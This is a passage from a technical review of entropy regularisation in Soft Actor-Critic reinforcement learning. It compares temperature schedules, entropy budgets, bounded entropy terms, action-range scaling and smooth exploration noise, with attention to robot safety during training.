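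The designer therefore has to train on the more pessimistic reward r̄ to protect the return on r. Ordinary SAC trains on r itself, and Eysenbach and Levine stress that the theorem does not make SAC robust with respect to r.

The adversary can use its budget for large changes in a few states or small changes in many. For discrete actions, the budget is at least the policy's total entropy over the episode, so a higher temperature can protect against larger changes. For continuous actions, this lower bound would mean little at SAC's usual target of −1 nat per action dimension, because the total entropy would be negative.

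A policy can also have a high expected return and still fail often. If perfect episodes earn 1,000 points, a policy that falls immediately in one episode out of ten still averages about 900. Massiani and colleagues distinguish high return from their own goal, which is for the machine to stay out of failure states under disturbance, whatever happens to its return.

Eysenbach and Levine's experiments compared SAC with TD3, an algorithm that learns a deterministic policy. In one task, a robot arm had to insert a peg into a hole, and an optimiser searched for the worst way to move the hole. Both algorithms succeeded when the shifts were small, but only SAC still succeeded at 1.5 and 2 centimetres. In another task, the arm pushed a puck to a goal, and only the policy with the highest temperature succeeded when the researchers moved the puck a long way mid-episode. When they put a new obstacle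 in the puck's path, SAC often got round it because it had learned several routes, while TD3 nearly always hit it. The theorem does not strictly cover new obstacles, because they make some previously common movements impossible and no finite budget allows that.

Yu and colleagues repeated a version of the obstacle test to see whether the entropy reward was necessary. An agent learned to cross an open square while avoiding two penalised areas, and then faced an L-shaped wall that was absent in training. Over 500 episodes, SAC averaged 9.46 points and SACLite 9.68. The maximum without the wall was about 10.3. The policy's randomness seems to have been enough in this task. But this is one simple task, and it measures return under a new obstacle, so it doesn't settle whether SACLite would match SAC on the pendulum.

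### Entropy settings in highway driving

*Evaluating the Robustness of SAC under Distributional Shifts in Driving Domain* (Polovina, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested the idea on simulated driving. Polovina trained SAC on a four-lane highway with 20 other vehicles, using four fixed temperatures and automatic tuning. Each setting had five seeds and 100,000 training steps. The first test varied only the number of other vehicles, between 10 and 130. The second also cut the road to two lanes and made the other drivers aggressive. The ranges below cover the four traffic levels.

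| Temperature | Crash rate, familiar road | Crash rate, harder road | Average reward, harder road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 12–22% | 64–71% | 85–95 |
| 0.05 | 2–4% | 4–16% | 116–120 |
| 0.2 | 0–2% | 10–16% | 117–121 |
| 0.9 | 0% | 0–4% | 135–139 |
| Automatic | 0–2% | 0–3% | 142–148 |

The results fit the view that entropy makes finished policies safer, and the agents with few crashes also earned more reward. The agent trained at the lowest temperature crashed in at least one episode out of eight even on the familiar road, although the thesis at one point describes this rate as "near-zero". That agent had also earned less than the others throughout training, so its crashes may reflect incomplete learning more than an inability to adapt.

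Polovina also averaged the actions of all five trained policies at every step and executed the result, rather than testing each policy separately. The standard errors in the thesis therefore show variation between test seeds, not between training runs of a single SAC policy. Averaging could also change the crash rate by itself, since it smooths out individual mistakes. Other evidence on driving is even more limited. *Evaluating Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Ortal, 2023) compared two target entropies with a single seed each, and neither agent had finished learning.

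### When entropy protects and when it misleads

Zhang and colleagues showed that the entropy bonus can draw an agent into states from which it can no longer succeed, while Massiani and colleagues found that it keeps an agent away from failure. Both effects occur because the soft value is higher in states where the agent can choose among more actions without losing reward. An agent near a dangerous edge has few such actions, so SAC avoids the edge. But if no action can reduce the agent's reward further after it has failed, the soft value counts every action, which raises the value of the failed state.

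A simple model shows which effect wins. Suppose a machine can stay safe indefinitely, earning r points per step, if its action stays within a viable range of width w. If it fails, it loses p points once and earns no further task reward. Let e be 1 if the episode then continues with the whole action range of width W available, and 0 if the episode ends. SAC prefers to stay safe when

$$\frac{r+\alpha\log w}{1-\gamma} \;>\; -p+\frac{e\,\alpha\log W}{1-\gamma}.$$

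The next table gives the penalty required when r = 0, W = 2, the temperature is 0.2 and the discount is 0.99.

| Width of the viable range | Penalty needed if the episode continues | Penalty needed if failure ends it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | above 5.8 | none |
| 1 | above 13.9 | any above zero |
| 0.2 | above 46.1 | above 32.2 |

Ending the episode at failure helps in all three cases because the agent can no longer collect entropy. Massiani and colleagues did this in their pendulum and Hopper experiments, and note that it acts as an extra penalty that grows with the temperature. In the bottom row, however, staying safe means negative entropy at every step, so ending the episode gives a higher return unless the failure penalty exceeds 32 points. A survival reward of 0.5 points per step would add a discounted total of 50 points, enough to keep the agent safe in every case in the table.

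The vehicle and quadrotor tasks on which SAC did badly had the features that make the bonus misleading. They required precise actions, and their rewards penalised distance and, for the quadrotor, tilt, with no separate penalty for failure. In Zhang and colleagues' toy problem, the agent loses 1 point on the bad branch but still slightly prefers it at a temperature of 1. Raising the loss by just over 0.3 points makes the agent prefer the good branch. Keeping the chance of taking the bad branch below one in a thousand requires raising the loss by about 7.3 points, and no finite increase brings the chance to zero.

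The two theorems are compatible because both let the temperature take any value and choose the rewards or penalty only after it is set. Zhang and colleagues choose rewards that create a trap at that temperature, while Massiani and colleagues choose a penalty large enough to deter the agent. In practice, a designer who raises the temperature should check the failure penalty again. The designer also has to recognise the failure in advance. A penalty for falling over, for example, does not stop a vehicle from drifting slowly off its path without reaching a state that counts as a failure.

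The results also depend on whether the deployed machine samples its actions or takes the most likely one, the mode. If the penalty is large enough, the mode is safe, while sampling leaves a small risk at every step. But in a trap like the toy problem, the mode always leads to the bad branch, and sampling would sometimes choose the good one. Sampling also helped SAC get around new obstacles. With SAC's squashed Gaussian, programs usually pass the Gaussian's mean through tanh and treat the result as the mode. If the Gaussian is wide, that action may not be the most probable one, and the theorem about finite actions does not establish whether it is safe.

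### The protection comes only after training

Massiani and colleagues' account applies to the best policy, after learning has succeeded. Untrained critics give viable and fatal actions about the same value, so the agent treats them all as options, even at the edge of a cliff. A failure penalty doesn't change this at first, because it enters the critics' training data only when the agent fails.

The pendulum policies trained for 250,000 steps in simulation and the Hopper policies for a million, and the published success rates do not include failures during training. Raising the temperature to make the finished policy more robust may well add to those failures. In the earlier quadratic example, the standard deviation of the actions is √(α/k), so raising the temperature from 0.2 to 0.8 doubles it. Massiani and colleagues advise against lowering the temperature during training when robustness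 matters. That advice is easy to follow in a simulator, but it could lead to expensive repairs on a robot that breaks when it falls.

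## How can entropy be scheduled or bounded during training?

Massiani and colleagues advise keeping the temperature high, which conflicts with a common practice of starting with a lot of randomness and reducing it during training. A designer can reduce it by lowering the temperature α directly, or by lowering the target entropy and letting automatic tuning find the temperature. The two methods give different results even when both schedules are linear.

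### Two linear schedules

A temperature schedule sets the price of entropy at each update, and the critics determine how random the policy becomes at that price. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *CrossSafe*, used such a schedule to train a filter that stops two-armed robots from hitting an obstacle. They lowered α from 0.2 to 0.02 over the first 20,000 gradient steps. If the decline was linear, the temperature after t steps was

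$$\alpha(t) = 0.2 - 0.18\,\frac{t}{20{,}000}.$$

In the earlier quadratic example, the policy's standard deviation is √(α/k), where k measures how sharply the Q-value drops as the action moves away from the best one. The table uses k = 10.

| Gradient steps | Temperature α | Standard deviation σ | Entropy lost per action number (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.141 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.11 | 0.105 | 0.30 |
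| 15,000 | 0.065 | 0.081 | 0.56 |
| 20,000 | 0.02 | 0.045 | 1.15 |

More than half of the drop in entropy comes in the last quarter of the schedule. Multiplying α by the same factor at every step would spread the drop evenly. Neither schedule narrows the policy while the critics give all actions about the same value.

The starting temperature was high for this task. The critic in CrossSafe estimates how close the robot will come to the obstacle, so its values are distances. If they are in metres, a Boltzmann policy at a temperature of 0.2 is only 1.6 times as likely to choose an action as one that leaves 10 cm less clearance. At 0.02, the ratio is about 150.

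A schedule based on gradient steps also does not depend on how much experience the robot has collected. Tabbara and colleagues ran 1,024 gradient steps between rounds of three episodes, so the temperature reached its final value after about 57 new episodes, or at most 17 minutes of simulated robot time. At that point, most of the data still came from the 400 or so trajectories recorded beforehand by an ordinary motion planner.

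A target schedule sets the entropy and leaves the price to automatic tuning. Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms*, used

$$\bar{\mathcal H}_t = -(2-c_t)\,d,$$

where d is the number of action dimensions and c_t falls linearly from 1 to 0.1 over training. The target therefore moves from the usual −1 nat per action number to −1.9.

| Share of training completed | Target per action number (nats) | σ that meets the target |
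|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1.00 | 0.089 |
| 50% | −1.45 | 0.057 |
| 100% | −1.90 | 0.036 |

The schedule narrows the policy by about 9 per cent in each tenth of training, whatever the size of the rewards. It takes effect only once the policy's entropy has fallen to the target, and until then how fast the temperature α falls matters more. Kleuker and colleagues started α at 0.2 and tried learning rates for it between 0.00005 and 0.003. With Adam, α would take about 46,000 updates to fall to 0.02 at the lowest rate and about 770 at the highest.

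Neither team tested its schedule separately. CrossSafe reduced the collision rate from 64 per cent to 40 per cent on the robots it was trained on and to 50 per cent on unfamiliar ones, but every version of the filter used the same temperatures. Kleuker and colleagues varied learning rates, discounts and batch sizes over roughly 27,000 training runs on 14 tasks, but gave all their SAC variants the same target schedule.

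*A Geometric Approach to Soft Actor-Critic with Zonotopes for Locomotion Learning* (Roditis, Filntisis and Maragos, 2026) multiplies the actor's temperature by 1.5 for the first 5,000 critic updates, then removes the multiplier in a single step instead of gradually. In the quadratic example, this multiplier widens the policy by 22 per cent and adds 0.2 nats per action dimension. An untrained actor with σ₀ = 1 is already within 0.02 nats of uniform, so the multiplier would mainly delay the policy's narrowing. The algorithm earned an average return of 7,170 on the simulated four-legged Ant, compared with 4,430 for SAC. However, it also changes how the critics handle disagreement, and the ablations varied only that part, so they don't isolate the multiplier's effect.

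### The case for starting high

*Target Entropy Annealing for Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* lowers the target entropy during training on tasks with discrete actions. According to the paper, a policy that commits early to the actions favoured by a poorly trained critic can get stuck with them, so the method starts the target at the maximum entropy, log|A| for |A| actions. It tracks a running mean and standard deviation of the policy's entropy, and multiplies the target by a constant factor below 1 only when the mean is close to the target and the standard deviation is small.

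The researchers compared this schedule with three constant targets, at 98, 50 and 1 per cent of the maximum, in 24 environments, most of them Atari games. The schedule did best in eight environments, more than any constant target did. In Ms. Pac-Man, it also did much better than a schedule that lowered the target at fixed times, under which the temperature became extremely high early in training.

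With two actions, for example, a policy that keeps 98 per cent of the maximum entropy has to take the worse action 42 per cent of the time, which requires a temperature of about three times the gap between the two Q-values. As the critics learn that one action is much worse, the gap grows and automatic tuning raises the temperature in proportion, so the policy still takes that action 42 per cent of the time, even if it causes a crash. The target applies to the average entropy over states, so the policy can be deterministic in some of them, but in at most 2 per cent.

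Wang and Ni (2020), in *Meta-SAC*, did away with the target entropy and adjusted the temperature according to its effect on performance. At each step, the program updates the actor and keeps track of how the new weights φ′ depend on α. It then asks the critic to evaluate the updated actor's mean action, μ, in a batch of starting states s₀, and changes α to reduce the loss

$$L(\alpha) = \mathbb{E}_{s_0}\big[-Q\big(s_0,\mu_{\varphi'(\alpha)}(s_0)\big)\big].$$

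The gradient passes through the actor's update, so this is a metagradient method. In the experiments, α was high early on and later fell almost to zero. On Humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot controlled by 17 numbers, Meta-SAC's final return was about 10 per cent higher than the other algorithms'. On three easier walking and hopping tasks, it performed about as well as SAC with automatic tuning.

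Wang and Ni also trained SAC on Humanoid with fixed temperatures from about 0.05 down to 0.001, and found that the small temperatures made the final policy worse. They concluded that the high temperature early in training had contributed to Meta-SAC's success. This is good evidence against keeping the temperature very low throughout a run, but weaker evidence against starting low and raising it later, because none of these fixed-temperature runs tested an increase. The comparison also measured return in a simulator, where a fall does no harm beyond ending the episode.

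### An entropy budget for the whole trajectory

Automatic tuning compares the policy's entropy at single steps with a target. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Your Entropy*, constrain the discounted sum of entropy over a whole trajectory instead. To estimate that sum, they train one critic for reward and another for entropy, with the targets

$$y_r = r+\gamma\,Q_r(s',a'), \qquad y_e = \gamma\big(\mathcal H(\pi(\cdot\mid s'))+Q_e(s',a')\big).$$

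The actor then maximises

$$Q_r(s,a)+\alpha\big(-\log\pi(a\mid s)+Q_e(s,a)\big).$$

This is SAC's usual objective split into parts, which helps when the temperature changes. An ordinary soft critic has to relearn its estimates because they include entropy bonuses weighted by the old temperature. Here neither critic's target contains α. If Q_r is 10 and Q_e is −50, halving the temperature from 0.1 to 0.05 immediately raises the combined value from 5 to 7.5. The split removes the drift that Yu and colleagues dealt with by dropping or centring the entropy reward. But the objective still rewards future entropy, so it can lead the agent into the traps that Zhang and colleagues described.

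The budget for the trajectory is

$$\mathcal H_{\text{budget}} = \frac{\rho\,\bar{\mathcal H}}{1-\gamma},$$

where H̄ is the usual target of −1 nat per action number and ρ is a scaling factor. For eight action numbers, ρ = 1 and a discount of 0.99, the budget is −800 nats. An agent could meet it with −8 nats at every step. It could also act more precisely for the first 50 steps, at −12 nats, and average −5.4 afterwards. A robot could therefore be careful during a risky start and explore more once it is steady. But the temperature is still the same in all states, so this works only if the critics know which states are risky.

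Zhan and colleagues added the budget to DSAC-T, a variant of SAC whose critics estimate the whole distribution of returns. They called the result DSAC-E and trained it five times on each of eight simulated tasks. The table shows average final returns on the four tasks with the largest improvements.

| Task | SAC | DSAC-T | DSAC-E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 9,336 | 10,829 | 12,542 |
| Ant | 6,427 | 7,086 | 8,640 |
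| Walker2d | 6,201 | 6,424 | 7,780 |
| Hopper | 2,483 | 3,660 | 3,901 |

Unlike the schedules from 2026, this method has an ablation. On Humanoid, raising ρ from 1 to 20 in DSAC-T added 626 points, separating the critics added another 331, and replacing the single-step target with the trajectory budget added another 756. The budget therefore seems to help on its own, although the ablation covers only this task.

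The choice of ρ is relevant to safety. Zhan and colleagues set it to 20 for Humanoid and Walker2d, because those robots fall over easily when their actions are too random, and to 1 for the other six tasks. Setting ρ to 20 implies an average entropy target of −20 nats per action dimension. If actions range from −1 to 1, a policy centred in the middle would need a standard deviation of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ to meet that target, which is far finer than any motor could execute. Actions concentrated at the limits can also have very negative entropy. Such a low target probably keeps pushing the temperature down for much of the run.

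A tighter budget, like a lower target entropy, does little to prevent the first falls. Zhan and colleagues also derive an upper limit on return that rises as the budget tightens. A higher limit allows a better policy but doesn't guarantee one, and on Humanoid the return dropped to 11,747 when ρ was 30.

### Bounding the entropy term

Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Sigmoid-Bounded Entropy for Real-World Robot Learning*, change the entropy term itself. Their algorithm, SigEnt-SAC, starts with the *surprisal* of each action number, sᵢ = −log πᵢ(aᵢ|s), whose average is the entropy. It then passes the surprisal through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function with a lower and an upper limit:

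$$h_i = \frac{h_{\max}}{1+\exp\big(-(s_i-m)/\tau\big)}.$$

The constant m sets the midpoint of the curve, and τ sets its steepness. The sum over the d action dimensions always lies between 0 and d × h_max. This sum replaces −log π in the critics' targets and the actor's loss.

The sigmoid limits the bonus for randomness but not the randomness itself. With h_max = 1, m = 0 and τ = 1, a surprisal of 0.67, typical of an untrained actor, gives a bonus of 0.66, so near-uniform actions earn almost the same bonus as in ordinary SAC. The bonus changes much more for a concentrated policy, where a surprisal of −5 counts as −5 in ordinary SAC but as 0.007 here. The pressure to widen such a policy also almost disappears, because the slope of the sigmoid at that point is about 0.007, compared with 1 for the ordinary term.

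Wu and colleagues designed the bounded term for agents that learn from a single demonstration. The ordinary entropy term is lowest at the policy's most likely action. For a Gaussian with σ = 0.1, the term is −1.38 at the mean and −0.26 at 1.5 standard deviations away. They argue that this lowers the estimated values around familiar actions and pushes the actor towards *out-of-distribution* actions, which the data do not cover. In their tests, a lower target entropy increased the share of such actions, defined as mean actions more than 0.3 away from the demonstrated one.

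That finding complicates the advice to choose a low target entropy for safety. A low-entropy policy makes small random movements, but its mean may drift to actions for which the critics have no training data. However, distance from one demonstration is a crude measure of danger, because a better way of doing the task also increases that distance.

The bounded bonus is always positive, so it can cause the reward inflation that Yu and colleagues described, which gives the agent a reason to delay reaching its goal. SigEnt-SAC still learned to finish quickly on real robots, and its policies needed 41 per cent fewer steps on average than the demonstrations.

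The four real-world tasks were pushing a cube with a robot arm, pushing a ball into a goal with a wheeled robot, and steering a four-legged robot and a humanoid around boxes. Each agent had one successful demonstration, a single greyscale camera and a reward only for success. The trained policies succeeded in all ten trials of every task, while policies that imitated 30 demonstrations succeeded in at most two out of ten. With only ten trials per task, the true success rate could still be as low as 74 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level.

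These tasks were also more forgiving than the Minitaur's. The agents gave high-level velocity commands rather than individual joint commands, so a random action presumably sent a walking robot in the wrong direction without making its legs collapse. The boxes moved when a robot hit them.

The experiments don't show how much the bounded entropy contributed. SigEnt-SAC also includes *gated behaviour cloning*, an imitation term that penalises the actor whenever its mean action is further than a set distance from the demonstrated one. This directly limits how far the robot strays, and Wu and colleagues credit it with reducing hardware wear. They varied the term's strength and found that learning became unstable when it was too weak and slow when it was too strong. They did not vary the entropy term in the same way. The algorithm also penalises high Q-values for actions missing from the data,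 which is a third possible reason for its success. Training SigEnt-SAC with ordinary entropy and everything else unchanged would show how much the bound contributes.

### Floors and ceilings on the temperature

A simpler safeguard is to limit the temperature. Roditis and colleagues keep log α between −3 and 2, so α stays between about 0.05 and 7.4 before the early multiplier is applied. Wang and Ni cap the temperature at 1.

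A floor on the temperature prevents the kind of collapse that occurred in Ms. Pac-Man, but it leaves some permanent randomness in the policy. At a temperature of 0.05, a Boltzmann policy needs a gap in Q-value of 0.7 points to reduce the chance of a fatal action to one in a million, and a modest failure penalty can create that gap. If the designer divides all the rewards by 100, the required gap is still 0.7 points, which equals 70 points on the old scale. A floor can also keep the policy's entropy above its target. In the quadratic example, a floor of 0.05 does this for the usual target whenever k is below about 6.

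A ceiling on the temperature guards against the runaway growth that Mohammadpour and colleagues produced with a narrow action range. But with a ceiling of 7.4, the critics might still have to value a safe action 102 points above an unsafe one to reduce the odds of choosing the unsafe one to one in a million. Even a ceiling of 1 doesn't make an agent favor safe actions while its critics assign all actions similar values.

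Capping the standard deviation σ limits the randomness directly. Tabbara and colleagues restrict log σ to between −5 and 0, which keeps σ at or below 1, but that cap is too loose to prevent near-uniform actions. An upper limit of −1.9 would keep σ below 0.15, making large movements rare as long as the mean action is near the middle of the range. However, the agent could then no longer make large exploratory movements unless its mean action moved.

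### More randomness as the critics learn?

Schedules that lower entropy during training make the policy most random at the start, when the critics have been trained on the fewest accidents. An untrained critic predicts both reward and danger poorly. Supporters of these schedules want the agent to try many actions before relying on the critic's reward estimates. On a fragile machine, though, the poor danger estimates are a reason to stay close to actions already known to be harmless. In an Atari game, the case for exploration clearly outweighs the case for caution because a failed experiment wastes only a few seconds of computing.

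A temperature that responds to uncertainty could avoid a fixed order. Fozi and Ebadzadeh (2025), in *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic with Adaptive Entropy Regularization*, use the variance V of the returns that the critic predicts. One version of their rule is

$$\alpha_{i+1} = \begin{cases}\alpha_i\exp\big(\beta(V_{\text{low}}-V_i)\big) & \text{if } V_i<V_{\text{low}},\\[2pt] \alpha_i\exp\big(-\beta(V_i-V_{\text{high}})\big) & \text{if } V_i>V_{\text{high}},\end{cases}$$

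where β sets the speed of adjustment. The agent becomes more random when the predicted outcome is nearly certain and less random when it varies widely. Suppose β is 0.1 and the thresholds are 2 and 4. A variance of 14 cuts the temperature by 63 per cent in one update, and it takes ten updates at a variance of 1 to undo the cut. Fozi and Ebadzadeh report that their method was more stable than SAC and DSAC-T on simulated control tasks.

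This is the right direction for a fragile machine, but variance is an imperfect signal because it reflects randomness in the outcomes as well as the critic's uncertainty. A gait that makes the machine fall half the time has a high variance even if the critic predicts its returns accurately. An untrained critic may also predict a low variance for a state the agent has never visited, and the rule would then raise the temperature when the agent should be careful. Disagreement between separately trained critics would measure uncertainty more closely, although they can all make the same error. The thresholds also depend on the units of reward, since multiplying all rewards by 10 multiplies the variance by 100.

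The rule also adjusts a single temperature for all states, so high variance on a cliff edge makes the agent more cautious on level ground too. Roditis and colleagues let α depend on a signal derived from the critics' uncertainty, but they average it over a batch, so it can't single out a dangerous state. SAC-AdaEnt, described earlier, decides state by state whether the actor should follow the soft critic, but it needs reliable Q-values.

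Sometimes uncertainty is a reason to explore more. In *Information-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Gas Source Localization using sUAS* (2026), Giri, Zhao and colleagues simulated a drone searching for a gas leak, with a policy trained by a version of Meta-SAC. A supervising program compares the gas readings with those predicted from its estimate of the leak's position. When the two differ, it gives more weight to the learned exploratory policy and less to a planner that relies on the estimate. The drone found nearly 80 per cent of moving sources, compared with about 30 per cent for classical methods, and had no safety violations. It could explore safely because the uncertainty was about where the gas came from, and a separate safety layer prevented collisions.

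None of these methods deliberately starts with a narrow policy and widens it as safety improves. A simple version could raise the target entropy from −2 to −1 nats per action dimension in ten steps of 0.1, taking each step only after a set number of episodes without a failure. The policy's standard deviation would grow from 0.033 to 0.089, or about 11 per cent per step. This requires an actor that is narrow from the start.

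Even a small increase in entropy can make rare movements much more frequent. For a robot with eight joints and episodes of 500 steps, the last of the ten entropy steps would increase the number of movements beyond ±0.3 from about one every two episodes to two per episode. A clean safety record before that step would be weak evidence that those movements are safe, because the narrower policy had rarely tried them.

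## How can training start with less randomness?

An engineer setting up SAC on a new machine should first check the range that actions are scaled to, because whether a standard deviation is small depends on that range. The next steps are to narrow the untrained actor's action distribution, smooth its noise and, where possible, start from an actor that can already do part of the task. Each of these changes has a drawback, usually less exploration, which may cause the agent to miss a better solution.

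### Action ranges that are too wide

*Getting SAC to Work on a Massive Parallel Simulator* (Raffin, 2025) describes a task in which a simulated Unitree A1, a four-legged robot with 12 joints, had to follow walking commands on flat ground. PPO solved the task within five minutes. SAC with its default settings never improved, and its robots made very large random movements.

The task converts each action number a into a target angle for one joint:

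$$q_{\text{target}} = q_0 + s\,a,$$

where q₀ is the joint's default angle and s is 0.25 radians. The declared limits on a turned out to be −100 and 100. The agent could therefore command a joint to turn 1,432 degrees, nearly four full turns, in either direction.

Such limits barely affect PPO, because it doesn't scale its Gaussian to match them. With the usual initial σ of 1, half of PPO's first commands are within 10 degrees of the default angle. Even after training, fewer than one in 1,000 of its actions lay outside the range from −5 to 5. SAC passes the same Gaussian through tanh and multiplies the result by 100, so only 4 per cent of its first actions are in that range, and half of its first commands are more than 840 degrees from the default angle. The joints can't turn that far, but the motor controller pushes harder the further a joint is from its target, so it drives the joints against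 their stops.

SAC first showed signs of learning when Raffin cut the action range to 3 per cent of its declared width. It solved the task once he also lowered the initial temperature to 0.006 and switched to a network like PPO's, although it still learned more slowly and less consistently than PPO. He made those last two changes together, so the result doesn't show how much the temperature mattered.

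Sabatini and colleagues calculate the range from the robot's joints instead of guessing it. For each joint, they take the distance from the default angle to the lower and upper limits and divide by s:

$$a_{\min} = -\frac{|q_{\min}-q_0|}{s}, \qquad a_{\max} = \frac{|q_{\max}-q_0|}{s}.$$

Training used soft limits, which keep the joint a little away from its mechanical stops. Hard limits made performance worse because they added positions that the controller never reaches in practice and that the policy had to learn to avoid.

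Suppose a joint has a default angle of 0.5 radians, soft limits of −0.5 and 2.5, and s = 0.25. Its action range is then −4 to 8, and the squashed action is a = 2 + 6 tanh(u). Because the default angle isn't halfway between the limits, the range isn't centered on zero, and an untrained actor with a mean of zero produces a = 2, which puts the joint 29 degrees away from its default angle. Sabatini and colleagues describe their first actions as close to the default position, but by their formula this is true only for joints whose default is midway between the limits. Setting the initial mean to artanh(−2/6), or about −0.35, would correct the offset in this example. This is worth checking before the first run on a robot that stands up only near its default stance.

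### When tight limits hold the robot back

A joint's target angle also controls how hard its motor pushes. With a position gain of 20 newton-metres per radian, a joint that is 0.1 radians from its limit can get at most 2 newton-metres of torque towards that limit if the target can't go past it. A robot recovering from a shove may need more. Raffin reports Nico Bohlinger's observation that policies often learn to command angles beyond the joint limits for this reason.

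In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) also base their action ranges on joint limits, but recommend removing the bounds if the robot can't produce enough torque. The bounds don't always hurt performance much. Their simulated humanoids learned to walk within joint-based bounds even when pushed every one to three seconds.

Restricting a robot's joint angles to prevent falls can limit how fast it learns to walk. In *Grow Your Limits*, Smith, Cao and Levine (2023) trained a real Unitree Go1 robot to walk from scratch. Each fall took up five to ten seconds, or 100 to 200 control steps, besides causing physical damage. An earlier method with a narrow, fixed range of joint angles learned to walk quickly but then stopped improving. Their method, APRL, starts with a narrow range and widens it. After 80,000 steps, roughly 80 minutes, the robot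 walked 1.4 times as fast with APRL as with the fixed range.

APRL makes the limit soft by subtracting a penalty from what the actor maximises:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[Q(s,a) - 10\sum_i \max\big(0,\,|a_i|-\varepsilon\big)\Big].$$

An action number may exceed ε, but every 0.1 beyond it incurs a 1-point penalty. The program raises ε a little at each step. It also trains a model to predict the robot's next state, and when the prediction error passes a threshold, it cuts ε by 10 per cent and starts raising it again from there. The robot's actions are therefore restricted more tightly when it steps onto a mattress or a joint jams.

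This is close to the schedule imagined at the end of the previous section, but it adjusts the action range instead of the target entropy. The range widens when the robot's movements become predictable, so it could also widen when the robot falls the same way every time. Smith and colleagues found that the method reduced falls compared with unrestricted exploration, but they don't present it as a safety guarantee. APRL also reinitialises its networks periodically, so the growing range may not explain all of the gain in speed.

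### A narrow actor and a low temperature

Once the range is right, the next setting is the actor's initial spread. The last layer of the actor turns a list of hidden features h into a mean and a log σ for each joint. Sabatini and colleagues initialise the two outputs differently:

$$\mu = W_\mu h \;\;\text{with small random } W_\mu, \qquad \log\sigma = 0\cdot h + \log 0.15.$$

The zero weights make σ equal to 0.15 in every state, and the only number to choose is the constant, log 0.15, which is about −1.9. Training can change the weights from the first update, so σ soon varies between states. The mean's weights are small rather than zero so that gradients can reach the earlier layers straight away.

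On the example joint, an initial σ of 0.15 in SAC corresponds to about 13 degrees. PPO's usual σ of 1, without squashing, corresponds to 14 degrees. SAC with this small initial spread therefore has about as much randomness as PPO in the same task.

The initial temperature is 0.001, so each nat of entropy adds only a thousandth of a point, and the critics need to learn only slight differences between actions to outweigh the bonus. The learning rate for the temperature is also low, at 0.00002. If each update moves log α by the learning rate, as Adam roughly does, the temperature can't rise above about 0.025 in a full run of 160,000 updates. A designer who copies the starting value but keeps a learning rate of 0.0003 loses this protection, because the temperature could then reach 1 in about 23,000 updates.

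Sabatini and colleagues tested the combined changes on seven simulated robots walking over rough ground. SAC matched PPO's return on the five quadrupeds and beat it on the two humanoids, the Unitree H1 and G1. PPO needed less computing time, and SAC's results varied more between random seeds. Some G1 policies followed commands well but made the robot move unnaturally.

These results show that SAC can learn well from a narrow start, but they don't show how much the narrow start contributed. The team also corrected the action ranges, stopped the critics from treating time limits as failures, trained them on rewards from five steps at a time, and used larger networks and a lower discount than PPO's. Sabatini and colleagues report that a small σ₀ made learning faster and more stable, because near-random robots fall too early to collect the long stretches of walking they need to learn from. But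 no published run changes σ₀ alone.

The results also don't measure damage, because the comparison covers return rather than falls. Each run used about 157 million transitions, equivalent to 36 days of continuous walking by one robot.

Seo and colleagues independently chose the same initial temperature, α = 0.001. In their humanoid tasks, a high initial temperature combined with an upper limit on σ of about 7.4 sometimes caused excessive exploration and made training unstable, so they lowered both, setting the limit to 1. Tuning α automatically from this value consistently worked better than using a fixed temperature.

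### Solutions that a narrow actor misses

An actor with a σ of 0.15 moves a given joint more than halfway to a limit about once in 4,000 steps. If a better gait requires two joints to do this at once, the actor tries it about once in 16 million steps. That could still happen ten times in a run of 157 million steps, but a single robot working at the Minitaur's rate would need more than eight days per attempt. Both estimates assume that the policy stays fixed, although its mean moves as it learns. Evidence from thousands of simulated copies therefore understates how much a narrow start could limit exploration on one real machine.

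Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *FLASHSAC*, tested how sensitive the final result is to the amount of randomness. They express the target entropy as a standard deviation:

$$\bar{\mathcal H} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,d\,\log\big(2\pi e\,\sigma_{\text{target}}^2\big),$$

where d is the number of action dimensions. Targets between 0.05 and 0.25 led to similar final scores on four simulated tasks with robot hands and a humanoid, although 0.15 to 0.2 worked best. That is reassuring, but the test changed the target and not the starting spread, and it used 1,024 simulated robots at once.

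Too little exploration can also leave a robot doing nothing. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) describes simulated robots that stayed still for long stretches while their average reward got worse. To fix this, the program paused automatic tuning whenever the average reward hadn't improved from one period to the next, and used a fixed temperature to raise the policy's entropy. A similar rule would suit a real robot only if standing still is the problem. If the reward has stopped improving because the robot keeps falling, more randomness is likely to make the falling worse.

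### Noise that doesn't change at every step

Even small actions can damage a machine if they change direction too often. Raffin, Kober and Stulp (2020), in *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, saw this on a flexible robot neck driven by four tendons. The agent could change each tendon's force by at most 5 newtons, 30 times a second, and the total force had to stay between 10 and 40 newtons. Despite these limits, the researchers had to stop ordinary SAC early because its noise was damaging the tendons, which would eventually have broken from friction on the bearings.

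Their solution, generalised state-dependent exploration (gSDE), makes the noise a function of the robot's state:

$$a = \mu(s) + \Theta\,z(s), \qquad \Theta_{ji}\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma_{ji}^2).$$

Here z(s) is the list of features in the actor's last hidden layer. The program draws a new random matrix Θ every n steps. Between draws, the same state always leads to the same action, and similar states usually lead to similar actions. With n = 1, the noise changes at every step, as in ordinary SAC.

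For any one state, the unsquashed action is still Gaussian, with standard deviation

$$\hat\sigma_j = \sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_{ji}^2\,z_i(s)^2}.$$

SAC can therefore compute entropy as before. But entropy measures only the spread of actions at a single step, so two policies with the same entropy can wear out a gearbox at very different rates.

The formula also explains why gSDE can start with a value as low as log σ = −3, the Stable-Baselines3 default. This gives each entry of Θ a standard deviation of about 0.05. With 300 features of size 0.3, the action's standard deviation is about 0.26.

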